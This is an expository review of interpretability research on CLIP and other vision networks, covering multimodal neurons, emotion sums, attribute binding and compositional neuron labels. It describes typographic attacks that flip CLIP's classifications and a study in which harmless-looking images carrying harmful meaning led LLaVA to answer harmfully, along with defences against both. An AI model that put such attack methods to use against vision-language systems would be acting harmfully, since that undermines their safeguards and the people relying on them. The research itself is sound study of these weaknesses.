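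Goh and colleagues looked at optimised images for each neuron, its dataset examples, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. Using such evidence, they classified a sample of 50 neurons by hand. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% unclear. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

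For a few neurons, the researchers divided the range from the lowest to the highest activation into equal intervals and collected the same number of images from each. Someone who could not see the activations then sorted the images into categories. A conditional probability plot shows the share of each category at each level of activation.

One of these neurons responds to Donald Trump. He was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 images and measured the neuron's activations in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The activations of these neurons have much thicker tails than a bell curve, for which values this high would be practically impossible. The neuron fired more weakly for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike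 Pence and Steve Bannon.

The lowest activations came from pictures of rappers, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four images in the sample concerned black or gay rights, so the team searched the web for both topics and took the top ten images for each. Most of these gave activations between about −3 and −6. The activations were measured before the ReLU, so they show which subjects lower the neuron's weighted input, but later layers do not receive these negative values because the ReLU sets them to zero.

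A conditional probability plot shows how often a strong activation comes from a picture of Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces a strong activation. If the neuron responded only weakly to nine out of ten pictures of him, those pictures would lie near zero among a vast number of unrelated images, and the plot would hardly change. To check for this, the team searched for photographs of various people giving speeches at a microphone and found that the neuron's median activation was highest for Trump.

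Region neurons each respond to a part of the world. They fire for the names of its countries and cities, and also for local buildings, clothing, animals, well-known people and faces of the most common ethnicity. Many fire for the right part of a world map, even an unlabelled one. By a conservative count, about 4% of the neurons in RN50-x4 are region neurons. Some also fire for local scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese. CLIP does not seem to connect words in those scripts with their meanings, so here the neurons respond to how the writing looks.

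RN50-x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one they call the East Africa neuron, although the country name that activates it most is Ghana, in West Africa. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium activations mostly reflected the ethnicity of people in the pictures. Their explanation is that almost any picture of a person gives weak evidence about region, whereas a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. Someone who looked only at the top images would describe it as a neuron for national symbols and miss what it responds to most of the time.

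### Neurons joined by spelling

The polysemantic neurons in CLIP often respond to things that have similar names but are otherwise unalike. Goh and colleagues call these conjoined neurons. One fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors.

A conjoined neuron falls between detecting one shared visual property and detecting two unrelated things, the two possibilities considered for InceptionV1's cat and car neuron. Its concepts share a few letters in the text facet, but in photographs they are as unrelated as cats and cars. Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for such neurons. The neuron may have formed early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, or the words may still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large print. Combining the concepts might also let the network use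 fewer neurons, as in superposition.

The links may also be coincidences, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. If 18% of about 2,560 neurons are polysemantic, there are roughly 460 of them. Many have several meanings, and each meaning has many associated words, so a few similar spellings would turn up by chance. A simple test for the first neuron would be to show CLIP images of other written words that begin with "Phil", such as "philharmonic" and "philosophy". If they activate it too, spelling is probably part of what it detects.

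Other evidence suggests that CLIP's image network mixes spelling with meaning. Goh and colleagues drew thousands of words as images, recorded the activations for each and subtracted the average over all words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "Paris" and "French", but also "Francis". Those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Lightbox". The same layer contains neurons that respond mainly to letter patterns, such as words ending in "-ing".

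### Words that change the classification

A facet that appears in visualisations could still have little effect on the network's answers. Goh and colleagues tested the text facet's effect by adding words to photographs, which they call a typographic attack. They printed a short text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often CLIP's top class changed to the intended one, excluding photographs that CLIP had already placed in that class.

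| Text on the photograph | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7 or 8% of the pixels. "Meow" and "$$$" are especially informative because they do not name the class, so CLIP must have learned to associate them with it. The team chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" after looking at the neurons. For example, OpenAI describes a finance neuron, number 1330, that fires for piggy banks and "$$$".

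These results show that text affects the classification, but they don't show that the effect passes through these neurons. One could test this by switching off the finance neuron and repeating the attack with "$$$". Later defences against typographic attacks have acted on other parts of the network. In CLIP models built as vision transformers, *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the information about written words to certain attention heads and sets their output to zero. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds units in such heads that fire for pictures that have only text in common. These units respond to the shapes of letters, not the meanings of words. Information about a word may therefore pass through units that detect only writing before it reaches a neuron that also responds to photographs.

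Goh and colleagues also tried the Stroop test on CLIP, which involves naming the ink colour of a word such as "RED" printed in blue. People slow down and make more mistakes on such words, and CLIP had a very high error rate. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, repeated the test with every combination of ten colour words and ten inks. When word and ink conflicted, CLIP chose the correct word for 97.8% of the images but the correct ink for only about 20%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, got every word right but only 5 to 6% of the inks.

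When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters into nonsense, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink colour. So CLIP can recognise the colour of lettering, but a colour word overrides the ink colour. Multifaceted neurons would help explain this. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The word "YELLOW" in blue ink should excite this neuron through its text facet, and we cannot tell from the activation alone which facet was responsible. Teker and colleagues did not examine single neurons, but they found that changing the word moved CLIP's embedding further than changing the ink colour did.

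Models that answer in sentences made similar mistakes. When six open models, mostly small ones from before 2025, were asked what colour a word was, only LLaVA named the ink colour more often than the word. Qwen2-VL answered correctly between 24% and 97% of the time, depending on how the question was phrased.

### How far a feature depends on images or text

A picture of the word "spider" is still a picture. CLIP's text network processes the same word as a string of letters, and the two networks meet only in their embeddings. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, asked how strongly each number in the embedding depends on images and on captions. They defined a modality dominance score for feature d, the number at position d in the embedding:

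R(d) = (1/M) Σᵢ |uᵢ(d)| / (|uᵢ(d)| + |vᵢ(d)|)

Here uᵢ is the embedding of picture i, vᵢ is the embedding of its caption, and M is the number of pairs, which was more than 10,000. If a feature is typically 0.3 for pictures and 0.1 for captions, its score is 0.75. Yan and colleagues called a feature image-dominant if its score was more than one standard deviation above the average, text-dominant if it was more than one standard deviation below, and cross-modal otherwise.

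The image-dominant features examined responded to repeated patterns and to blue water. One text-dominant feature responded to captions about affectionate couples. Most of its top pictures contained red, and one showed a couple by the sea. This fits the idea that some things are easier to express in words than in pictures, but there were few examples.

Yan and colleagues also removed each group of features and measured how well a classifier still worked. Removing the 426 image-dominant features lowered accuracy on pictures from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after removing 426 random ones. Removing the 554 text-dominant features lowered accuracy on captions from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. The differences are in the expected direction but small. These group sizes leave only 44 cross-modal features out of 1,024, although Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal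 features as the majority. The sizes are also hard to reconcile with the stated definition, since most scores in a typical distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average. The experiment may have divided the features in some other way.

Yan and colleagues got a stronger result with pictures that look harmless but whose embeddings carry the meaning of a harmful phrase. LLaVA gave a harmful answer to these pictures in 73% of attempts. When the researchers altered the pictures so that text-dominant features matched those of a benign picture, the rate fell to 25%. Matching image-dominant features reduced it only to 63%. The features that captions activate most are therefore also important for this kind of meaning when it comes from a picture.

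This score compares the image network with the text network, whereas Goh and colleagues studied neurons within the image network, such as the Spider-Man neuron, that respond to both photographs and writing. They considered agreement between the two networks less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to produce it. *Better Together* (2025) found that in a model trained without matching images and text in pairs, many neurons still gave correlated responses to the visual and verbal parts of the same example. The correlation was mostly higher for sincere examples than for sarcastic ones, in which a person's face and words often disagree.

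Sparse features may split some of these neurons further. When Yan and colleagues re-expressed CLIP's embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, the top examples for each feature became more alike, and the features were more evenly spread between image and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that features are more coherent if the method allows separate directions for images and text. An apparently single feature for a concept may therefore sometimes be a mixture of two.

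A person or model still has to judge whether two directions mean the same thing. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) has a model describe a sparse feature's images and texts separately, and then uses CLIP and a similar network, ALIGN, to measure how close the two descriptions are. This is practical for thousands of features, but a model like CLIP may share the associations that the researcher wants to test.

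### Concepts or associations

Neuron 244 responds to Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues avoided calling such neurons "concept neurons" because they thought the term would encourage people to read too much into them. They compared the neurons to topics, which are groups of things that tend to come up together. For example, a neuron for Barack Obama also fires for Michelle Obama, and one for mornings fires for breakfast.

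The Trump neuron partly supports both readings. Its strongest activations are highly selective, as one would expect if it represented Trump himself. But later layers receive a number rather than a yes or no, so its weaker activations also affect them. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises, and represents them with combinations of related neurons. The Trump neuron contributes to recognising Mike Pence, for example, so its activation cannot simply mean that Trump is in the picture.

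Region neurons also don't match concepts well. A neuron that represented the concept of the United States should respond to "San Diego", but the United States neuron generally does not fire for the names of American cities. More specific neurons, such as one for the West Coast, do. The Europe neuron does fire for European cities, so broad neurons do not always fail to respond to narrower terms.

Some CLIP neurons have harmful associations. OpenAI lists a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These associations presumably come from the pictures and captions CLIP was trained on. They are hard to reconcile with the view that each neuron represents a single, distinct concept.

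Human cells also respond to associated things. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) studied 261 units that responded to more than one picture. It measured how closely two people or places were associated by how often they appeared together on the web. Pairs that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs, and visual similarity did not explain the difference. But each cell reflects very few of the possible associations. A unit that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of responding to a strongly associated one, compared with 1% for a weakly associated one.

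One neuron in the human recordings fired for Jennifer Aniston and for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not for the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, take this as a sign of a personal memory rather than a category such as "the cast of *Friends*". In CLIP, by contrast, Goh and colleagues found no neuron for Aniston, but they did find one for *Friends* that fires for her. Human cells can also acquire an association within hours, whereas CLIP's weights stay fixed after training.

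Researchers dispute how to interpret the human cells. R. Cao, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some of them respond to faces that look alike rather than to a person's identity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted weak responses. Quian Quiroga has a stake in the question because he led the 2005 work, but showing a picture once does provide only weak evidence that a cell responds to it. Visual similarity also can't explain why a cell fires for a written name.

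CLIP also recognises things for which nobody has found a neuron. OpenAI reported that the model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. The team found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model encoded the city as a direction or a more complicated shape in activation space.

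## How CLIP represents emotions by adding neurons together

Goh and colleagues could not break San Francisco down into simpler concepts, but they had more success with emotions. English has many more words for feelings than CLIP's image network has emotion neurons, yet CLIP recognises some less common feelings. Cammarata, a member of the team, found that it represents many of these feelings by adding simpler neurons together. Boredom, for example, is roughly a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" neuron.

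The image network has dozens of emotion neurons. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and to surprised faces, even when most of the face is hidden. Some neurons that mainly respond to other things also help represent emotions. For example, a neuron for jails contributes to "persecuted", and one for question marks contributes to "curious".

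### From a phrase to a weight for every neuron

To get the picture's embedding, which CLIP compares with the caption's, an attention layer takes a weighted average over all positions in the last convolutional layer. The weights in this average depend on the picture, so the score is not exactly a weighted sum of neurons. But if the activations are much the same at every position, it makes no difference how the layer weights them. Goh and colleagues therefore ignored the arrangement of the picture and used the approximation

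logit = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

Here x_img is the vector of neuron activations in the last convolutional layer, x_text is the caption's embedding, and W is a fixed matrix with one row for every image neuron. The denominator contains the lengths of the two vectors. The numerator is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed.

For the caption "I feel bored", the product W x_text is a list with one positive or negative weight for each image neuron. CLIP produces a new set of weights for every caption, whereas the weights of a class neuron in an ImageNet network stay the same after training.

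Goh and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, fixing a neuron and searching for the text that gave it the highest score. For the jail neuron, the search produced text fragments containing "inmate" and "guilty".

The researchers described the approximation as somewhat extreme, so they checked it for each emotion sum they published. They took the image neuron with the largest weight, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that the neuron pushes the score in the expected direction. The check doesn't test the other neurons in the sum or measure how much the sum leaves out.

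### Bored, surprised and intimate

A list of thousands of weights is hard to read, so the team looked for a few neurons that distinguish each emotion from the others. They took a list of common emotion words from psychology and put each word into three phrases, such as "i am feeling bored" and "a photo of me with a bored expression on my face". They calculated the neuron weights for every phrase, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion word from those weights. The classifier was a sparse logistic regression, a linear model whose training pushes most coefficients to zero. The team then manually removed the neurons that respond to bigrams, such as pairs of letters.

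| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shock |

Neurons for objects and activities can also be part of an emotion. A lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", and a painting neuron to "creative".

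A sum can be large even when some of its parts are missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caption "relaxed" gives the relaxed neuron a weight of 1, "grumpy" gives the grumpy neuron a weight of 1, and "bored" gives each of the two neurons a weight of 0.7.

| Relaxed neuron | Grumpy neuron | Score for "relaxed" | Score for "grumpy" | Score for "bored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
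| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A very relaxed face gets the same score for "bored" as one that looks both relaxed and grumpy. But CLIP assigns the caption with the highest score, so it labels only the second face "bored". Comparing captions' scores can therefore make a plain sum behave like a conjunction. This depends on which captions the user offers, because without "relaxed" on the list, CLIP would label the first face "bored" too.

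The team also looked for patterns in the weights of all the emotion words, using non-negative matrix factorisation, a kind of factor analysis that approximates each word's weights as a sum of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, the result roughly matched valence and arousal, which psychologists often use to describe how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. With seven, it nearly matched a well-known division into happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, except that a category related to affection replaced "disgusted". This category contained "loving" and "valued" but also "lonely" and "insignificant".

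So the way the words share neurons resembles how psychologists group them. This is somewhat expected, because people wrote the captions that CLIP learned from. The affection category also suggests that the weights partly reflect what people talk about together, since loneliness and love are very different feelings but related topics.

### Three neurons for each ImageNet class

Short sums of neuron activations can also identify objects. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from CLIP's neurons, using only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of photographs, which is poor by modern standards but well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

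Many ImageNet classes share neurons. For example, a bird neuron counts as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string instrument neuron for violins and banjos. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that a Labrador is a dog and a dog is a mammal. CLIP's neurons roughly follow this hierarchy, although the hierarchy was not part of its training. Exceptions include a neuron that groups classes related to water.

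A shared dog neuron can't distinguish a husky from a papillon, so the other neurons in each sum must. Sharing neurons in this way lets a network represent many more things than it has neurons. For example, 100 neurons can form 161,700 sets of three.

The weights for ImageNet classes come from a new classifier trained on labelled photographs, whereas the weights for "I feel bored" come from CLIP itself, and the regression only selects among the neurons. The ImageNet results show that a few neurons contain enough information to recognise many classes, but CLIP may use other neurons when it compares a photograph with the caption "a photo of a husky".

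### Concepts built inside the network and concepts read out at the end

InceptionV1 builds its car neuron from window and wheel detectors, and neurons in later layers can use its output. CLIP, by contrast, adds its relaxed and grumpy neurons together only when someone compares the picture with a caption about boredom, so its image network doesn't need a neuron for boredom itself.

The emotion sums are therefore evidence that CLIP reads out complex concepts as sums of neurons, but not that it builds neurons out of simpler ones. The grumpy neuron may well combine detectors for mouths and eyebrows, but we would have to trace the weights leading into it to show that. Part of the composition also happens in the text network, which has to turn the word "bored" into an embedding that gives weight to the right image neurons.

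The sums have weaknesses even as evidence about reading out emotions. The team cleaned them by hand and published only a selection. The regression also selected from thousands of neurons using only three phrases for each emotion, so other small sets of neurons might have identified the words equally well. Repeating it with different phrases would show whether "relaxed" and "grumpy" come up again.

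Some of the sums also don't look like definitions. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. Goh and colleagues warn that CLIP seems to use spurious correlations from its training data to describe emotions. The more convincing sums could also come from such correlations. Captions may mention boredom alongside pictures of relaxed and grumpy people, and we may notice this sum because it happens to make sense as a definition.

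### From colours and shapes to abstract concepts

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) follows abstract concepts through the layers of a network. It suggests that networks recognise such concepts through concrete things that stand for them. An icon for "angry", for example, may show flames and an upset face. This resembles metonymy in language, where the name of one thing stands for something closely related.

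They selected 1,355 words that people had rated as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which icons often depict with test tubes. They then collected 269,610 icons, about 200 for each word. A language model listed what was visible in the icons and labelled each item as a perceptual attribute (such as a colour or shape), an object, an abstract concept or text. People who checked lists of ten items against the icons found on average 0.68 items missing, compared with 8.36 for random lists.

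Ding and colleagues trained transcoders to trace circuits in a CLIP vision transformer and in DINOv2. A transcoder is an added network that imitates one block of neurons using many sparse features, here 49,152 per layer. Replacing all 12 blocks in CLIP with transcoders lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Ding and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution to later features as PURE does, by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient.

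Ding and colleagues then worked backwards from the score for the abstract concept. They gave the score a credit of 1 and divided it among the features that raised the score, in proportion to their contributions. If two features contributed 3 and 1, they received 0.75 and 0.25. They then divided each feature's credit among earlier features in the same way. Features that lower an activation receive no credit, so the resulting circuits leave out inhibition.

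In CLIP, colours, shapes and other perceptual attributes received the most credit in every layer, while the share of objects, abstract concepts and text rose gradually with depth. Some paths led from perceptual attributes through objects to the abstract concept, but many stayed mostly perceptual throughout. CLIP processed icons that mainly show a written word through a separate route. One path for "bang" went from black strokes through a feature for fonts to the word itself. This text route was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned without captions.

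Three people also judged whether the concrete features in these circuits had a recognisable relation to the abstract concept. Among the links on which a majority agreed, 45.6% were metonymic in the intended sense. Including other specific relations, such as literal depictions, raised the share to 74.6%, compared with 22.9% for deliberately mismatched pairs, so the features are usually relevant to the concept.

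Ding and colleagues found that a concrete concept's importance in the circuit had a correlation of only about 0.07 with how strongly its word was associated with the abstract word in the training captions. They conclude that caption statistics do not explain the circuits. If they are right, this is also some evidence against explaining the emotion sums by captions alone. But errors in naming the features would also weaken the correlation.

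Such errors are quite possible. Ding and colleagues named each feature after the items whose presence correlated with its activation, then kept only the names of items visible in the current icon. The same feature can therefore be named "red" in one icon and "circle" in another. This makes each path easy to read but hides polysemantic features.

To test whether the circuits matter, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. When they added fairly strong noise to features that held half of the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. However, the two groups were matched only in number, and about 95% of features are inactive for any one icon, so many features in the comparison group may have contributed nothing even before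 the noise was added.

A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Ding and colleagues disrupted everything outside the circuit, then restored the other features, starting with the most active. Keeping only the circuit intact hardly helped. Restoring the most active 3% of outside features brought the score for the concept back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. When a random set of features replaced the circuit, the score stayed below 25% with the same 4% restored. The circuit therefore needs some of the most active outside features, but they can't replace it.

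These results are stronger evidence than the emotion sums that abstract concepts depend on simpler ones inside the network. But they don't confirm the order from colours to objects to abstract concepts, because the noise affected all kinds of features on a path together. A direct test would hold a flame feature fixed while changing the colours that normally activate it. If those colours affect the score for "angry" through the flame feature, the score should then change much less. Icons are also simpler and more conventional than photographs, so networks may recognise abstract concepts differently in real scenes.

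### Which attribute belongs to which object

Suppose a picture shows an angry man and a happy woman. The neurons for anger, happiness, men and women are all active. They would be equally active if the man were happy and the woman angry, so a sum of these neurons gives both pictures the same score. Working out which attribute belongs to which object is called the binding problem.

CLIP often fails to track which attribute belongs to which object. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP a picture of a red square and a green circle and highlighted the areas that most raised the score for a caption. For "a green circle", they highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which the picture did not contain, they highlighted both shapes.

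They suspected that superposition was responsible. Using 500 simple drawings, they found neurons that respond to several features, including one that fires for circles, squares and the colour pink. They then reported a weak correlation between the superposition of two features and how often CLIP's embeddings confused them. But their measure of superposition simply adds up how strongly each neuron prefers either feature:

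S = Σᵢ (pᵢ + qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are neuron i's preferences for the first and second feature, as shares of all its preferences. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, S is 2. If both neurons respond equally to red and squares, S is also 2. The measure therefore can't tell whether two features share neurons. The errors they counted were also confusions between single features, not wrong pairings. Superposition may still contribute to binding failures, but this experiment doesn't show it.

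Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP often does encode which attribute belongs to which object. They asked CLIP to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". On three sets of artificial scenes, it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time in the first set, compared with 12% for guessing. This included pairings that they had not seen in training. So the image embedding contains the pairings, but CLIP loses them when it compares the image with a caption. Applying a single learned matrix to the text embeddings improved the matching.

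CLIP's embeddings behave like lists of concepts, but they also record which concepts belong together. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for each object. Each object vector contains information beyond the sum of its concept vectors. When the researchers subtracted the vectors for the separate concepts from the image embeddings, a classifier's accuracy at naming concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy at naming whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

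One way to get such object vectors is to multiply the concept vectors. As a made-up example, let red = (1, −1), blue = (1, 1), cube = (1, 1) and sphere = (1, −1).

| Scene | Sum of all four concepts | Colour times shape, added over both objects |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | (4, 0) | (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2) |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (4, 0) | (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2) |

Adding the concepts gives the same result for both scenes, whereas multiplying colour and shape first gives different ones.

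CLIP does not seem to follow such a simple rule. When Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's image embeddings from the concepts in a scene, a classifier could identify the objects from at most 20% of the predictions for new combinations of colour and shape. They suggest that CLIP's image and text networks each learn many combinations separately and therefore represent new ones differently. By contrast, models they trained from scratch on enough artificial combinations recognised new objects almost perfectly, and had embeddings close to what multiplication would give.

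This bears on a dispute about whether models like CLIP can ever solve the problem. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argued that no such model can represent both a picture's basic content and its pairings. In their proof, they look for the embedding that is as close as possible to the objects in the picture and as far as possible from all others, and conclude that it must be a sum of the object embeddings. But to recognise objects, a model only has to score those present above those absent, and many other embeddings allow that. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) shows that embeddings can represent both content and pairings, so any impossibility proof needs further assumptions.

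Lo attributes much of the problem to training. CLIP learns to distinguish the correct caption from captions of other pictures, which rarely contain the same words in different pairings. If p is the share of wrong captions that do, ignoring the pairings raises the training loss by at most about p · log 2, plus a term that is very small when other captions are easy to rule out. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words, p · log 2 is about 0.00007, so learning the pairings would barely reduce the loss. In tests of 18 models, NegCLIP made the most use of the available room to separate swapped captions, and its training had deliberately included such captions.

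A single embedding also loses information when a scene is crowded. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DINOv2 pictures containing 18 coloured shapes chosen from 64 possible combinations. They estimated that the network's summary vector for the whole picture contained 48.5% of the information about which combinations were present, while the vectors for all the patches together contained 92.2%. A classifier limited to weighted sums could extract only 14.3% from the summary vector, but one that could also multiply pairs of its entries extracted 44.9%. A simple sum like the one for boredom would therefore miss most of the information about pairings in the summary. Huang and colleagues measured only what a trained classifier can extract, so it is unclear how much of this information models use.

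## Describing neurons with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes each neuron with a few words joined by AND, OR and NOT, whereas the emotion sums describe a word with a few neurons. One neuron, for example, got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A computer finds these labels by comparing the neuron's activations with photographs in which people have outlined and named what they see. Nobody has to interpret an optimised image, but a label can contain only concepts that someone has annotated.

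The method extends Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 and which gives each neuron the single concept that matches it best.

### From activations to a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, such as bedrooms and airports. Their photographs came with annotations for 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. A scene label such as "bedroom" covers the whole photograph, while the others cover only certain pixels. For each neuron, the procedure is as follows:

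1. Run all the photographs through the network and enlarge the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the photograph.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all pixels in the dataset. The pixels above it form the neuron's mask.
3. Compare this mask with the mask of every concept, and keep the ten concepts that match best.
4. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
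5. Repeat step 4 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Beam search keeps only the best few candidates at each step. It is necessary because these operators can join three of the 1,105 concepts in about 12 billion ways.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|

Here N is the set of pixels in the neuron's mask and L is the set of pixels that satisfy the formula. The IoU is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels.

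Suppose a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels. "Water" covers 120 pixels, 40 of them inside the mask, and "river" covers 60 other pixels, 30 of them inside the mask.

| Formula | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 40 | 100 + 120 − 40 = 180 | 0.22 |
| river | 30 | 100 + 60 − 30 = 130 | 0.23 |
| water OR river | 70 | 100 + 180 − 70 = 210 | 0.33 |

Adding a concept with OR can raise the IoU even if most of the concept's pixels lie outside the mask. If the new concept adds i pixels inside the mask and e pixels outside it, the IoU changes from I/U to (I + i)/(U + e), which is higher whenever i/e exceeds I/U. Suppose "boat" adds 10 pixels, 3 of them inside the mask. The IoU rises from 70/210 (0.333) to 73/217 (0.336), although 70% of the added pixels lie outside the mask.

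The requirement is even weaker at the scores that real neurons get. At an IoU of 0.06, a concept improves the formula if about 6% of its new pixels fall inside the mask. This is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, so the added concepts are usually related to the neuron's activity, but the relation can be loose. The best score also can't fall when the maximum length increases, because the shorter formulas remain available. A higher IoU for longer formulas is therefore weak evidence that neurons combine concepts.

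### What an OR can mean

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. If a formula and a neuron's mask cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that only 18% of each overlaps the other. So even ten concepts leave most of a typical neuron's strongest activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest may be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or concepts that nobody annotated.

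The formulas below come from the paper's unselected list of the first 40 neurons. Mu and Andreas wrote the descriptions in the last column after looking at the photographs.

| Best single concept | Best formula found with three | IoU | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| vineyard | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057 → 0.127 | fields of plants |
| bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063 → 0.098 | bookcases and fire stations |
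| boxing ring | boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers | 0.038 → 0.061 | fences and horizontal lines |
| red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045 → 0.058 | red things |

OR means something different in nearly every row. Vineyards, orchards and corn fields are plausible facets of one concept. Bookcases and fire stations seem to be unrelated, which would make that neuron polysemantic. A boxing ring and a corral both have rails, but the annotations include no concept for rails, so the search could only list things that have them. The search could have used "red", but three scenes that often contain red matched the mask better.

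In the worked example, "water OR river" may likewise describe a single concept. If the annotators had used one word for all water, the neuron would have got a one-word label with the higher score. We therefore can't infer how many facets a neuron has from the number of terms in its formula.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 88, or 69%, combined their concepts in a meaningful way. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Fifty of the 88 had formulas whose words were related, such as words for towers or bathrooms. Another 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection, although the photographs looked alike. One of these neurons, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", apparently detects vertical rails. The remaining 10 detect a narrower version of an annotated concept, such as water that is not blue.

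Someone who read only the formulas would probably have called those 28 neurons polysemantic, as well as the 40 that Mu and Andreas placed in that group. Looking at the photographs reverses that judgement for 28 of the 68 neurons, so the formula alone is a poor test of whether a neuron's meanings are related.

AND is also narrower than in ordinary use, because both concepts must apply to the same pixel. "Table AND dining room" marks the tables in pictures of dining rooms. But no pixel belongs to both a window and a wheel, so "window AND wheel" matches nothing. A car neuron that fires at windows and wheels only when both are present might get the label "window OR wheel", although it computes a conjunction. Mu and Andreas also left out relations such as "above" and "below", so their formulas can't describe windows above wheels.

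### Labels and the network's mistakes

Mu and Andreas next asked whether neurons with better labels are more useful to the network. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. This accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation is weak and may come from the images, since a neuron that fires for clearly visible, well-annotated objects may simply be active when the scene is easy to recognise.

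They found the opposite correlation, −0.60, in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Neurons with simple formulas often followed crude rules that can cause the network to make mistakes, such as treating the word "nobody" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

Mu and Andreas also used some formulas to predict mistakes the network would make on pictures. The neuron labelled as detecting water that is not blue is one of the main contributors to the class "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, the network classified the picture as "grotto" instead, as did other networks trained on the same places. Another neuron, which contributes to "clean room", also fires for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, only the network they had studied changed its classification to "clean room".

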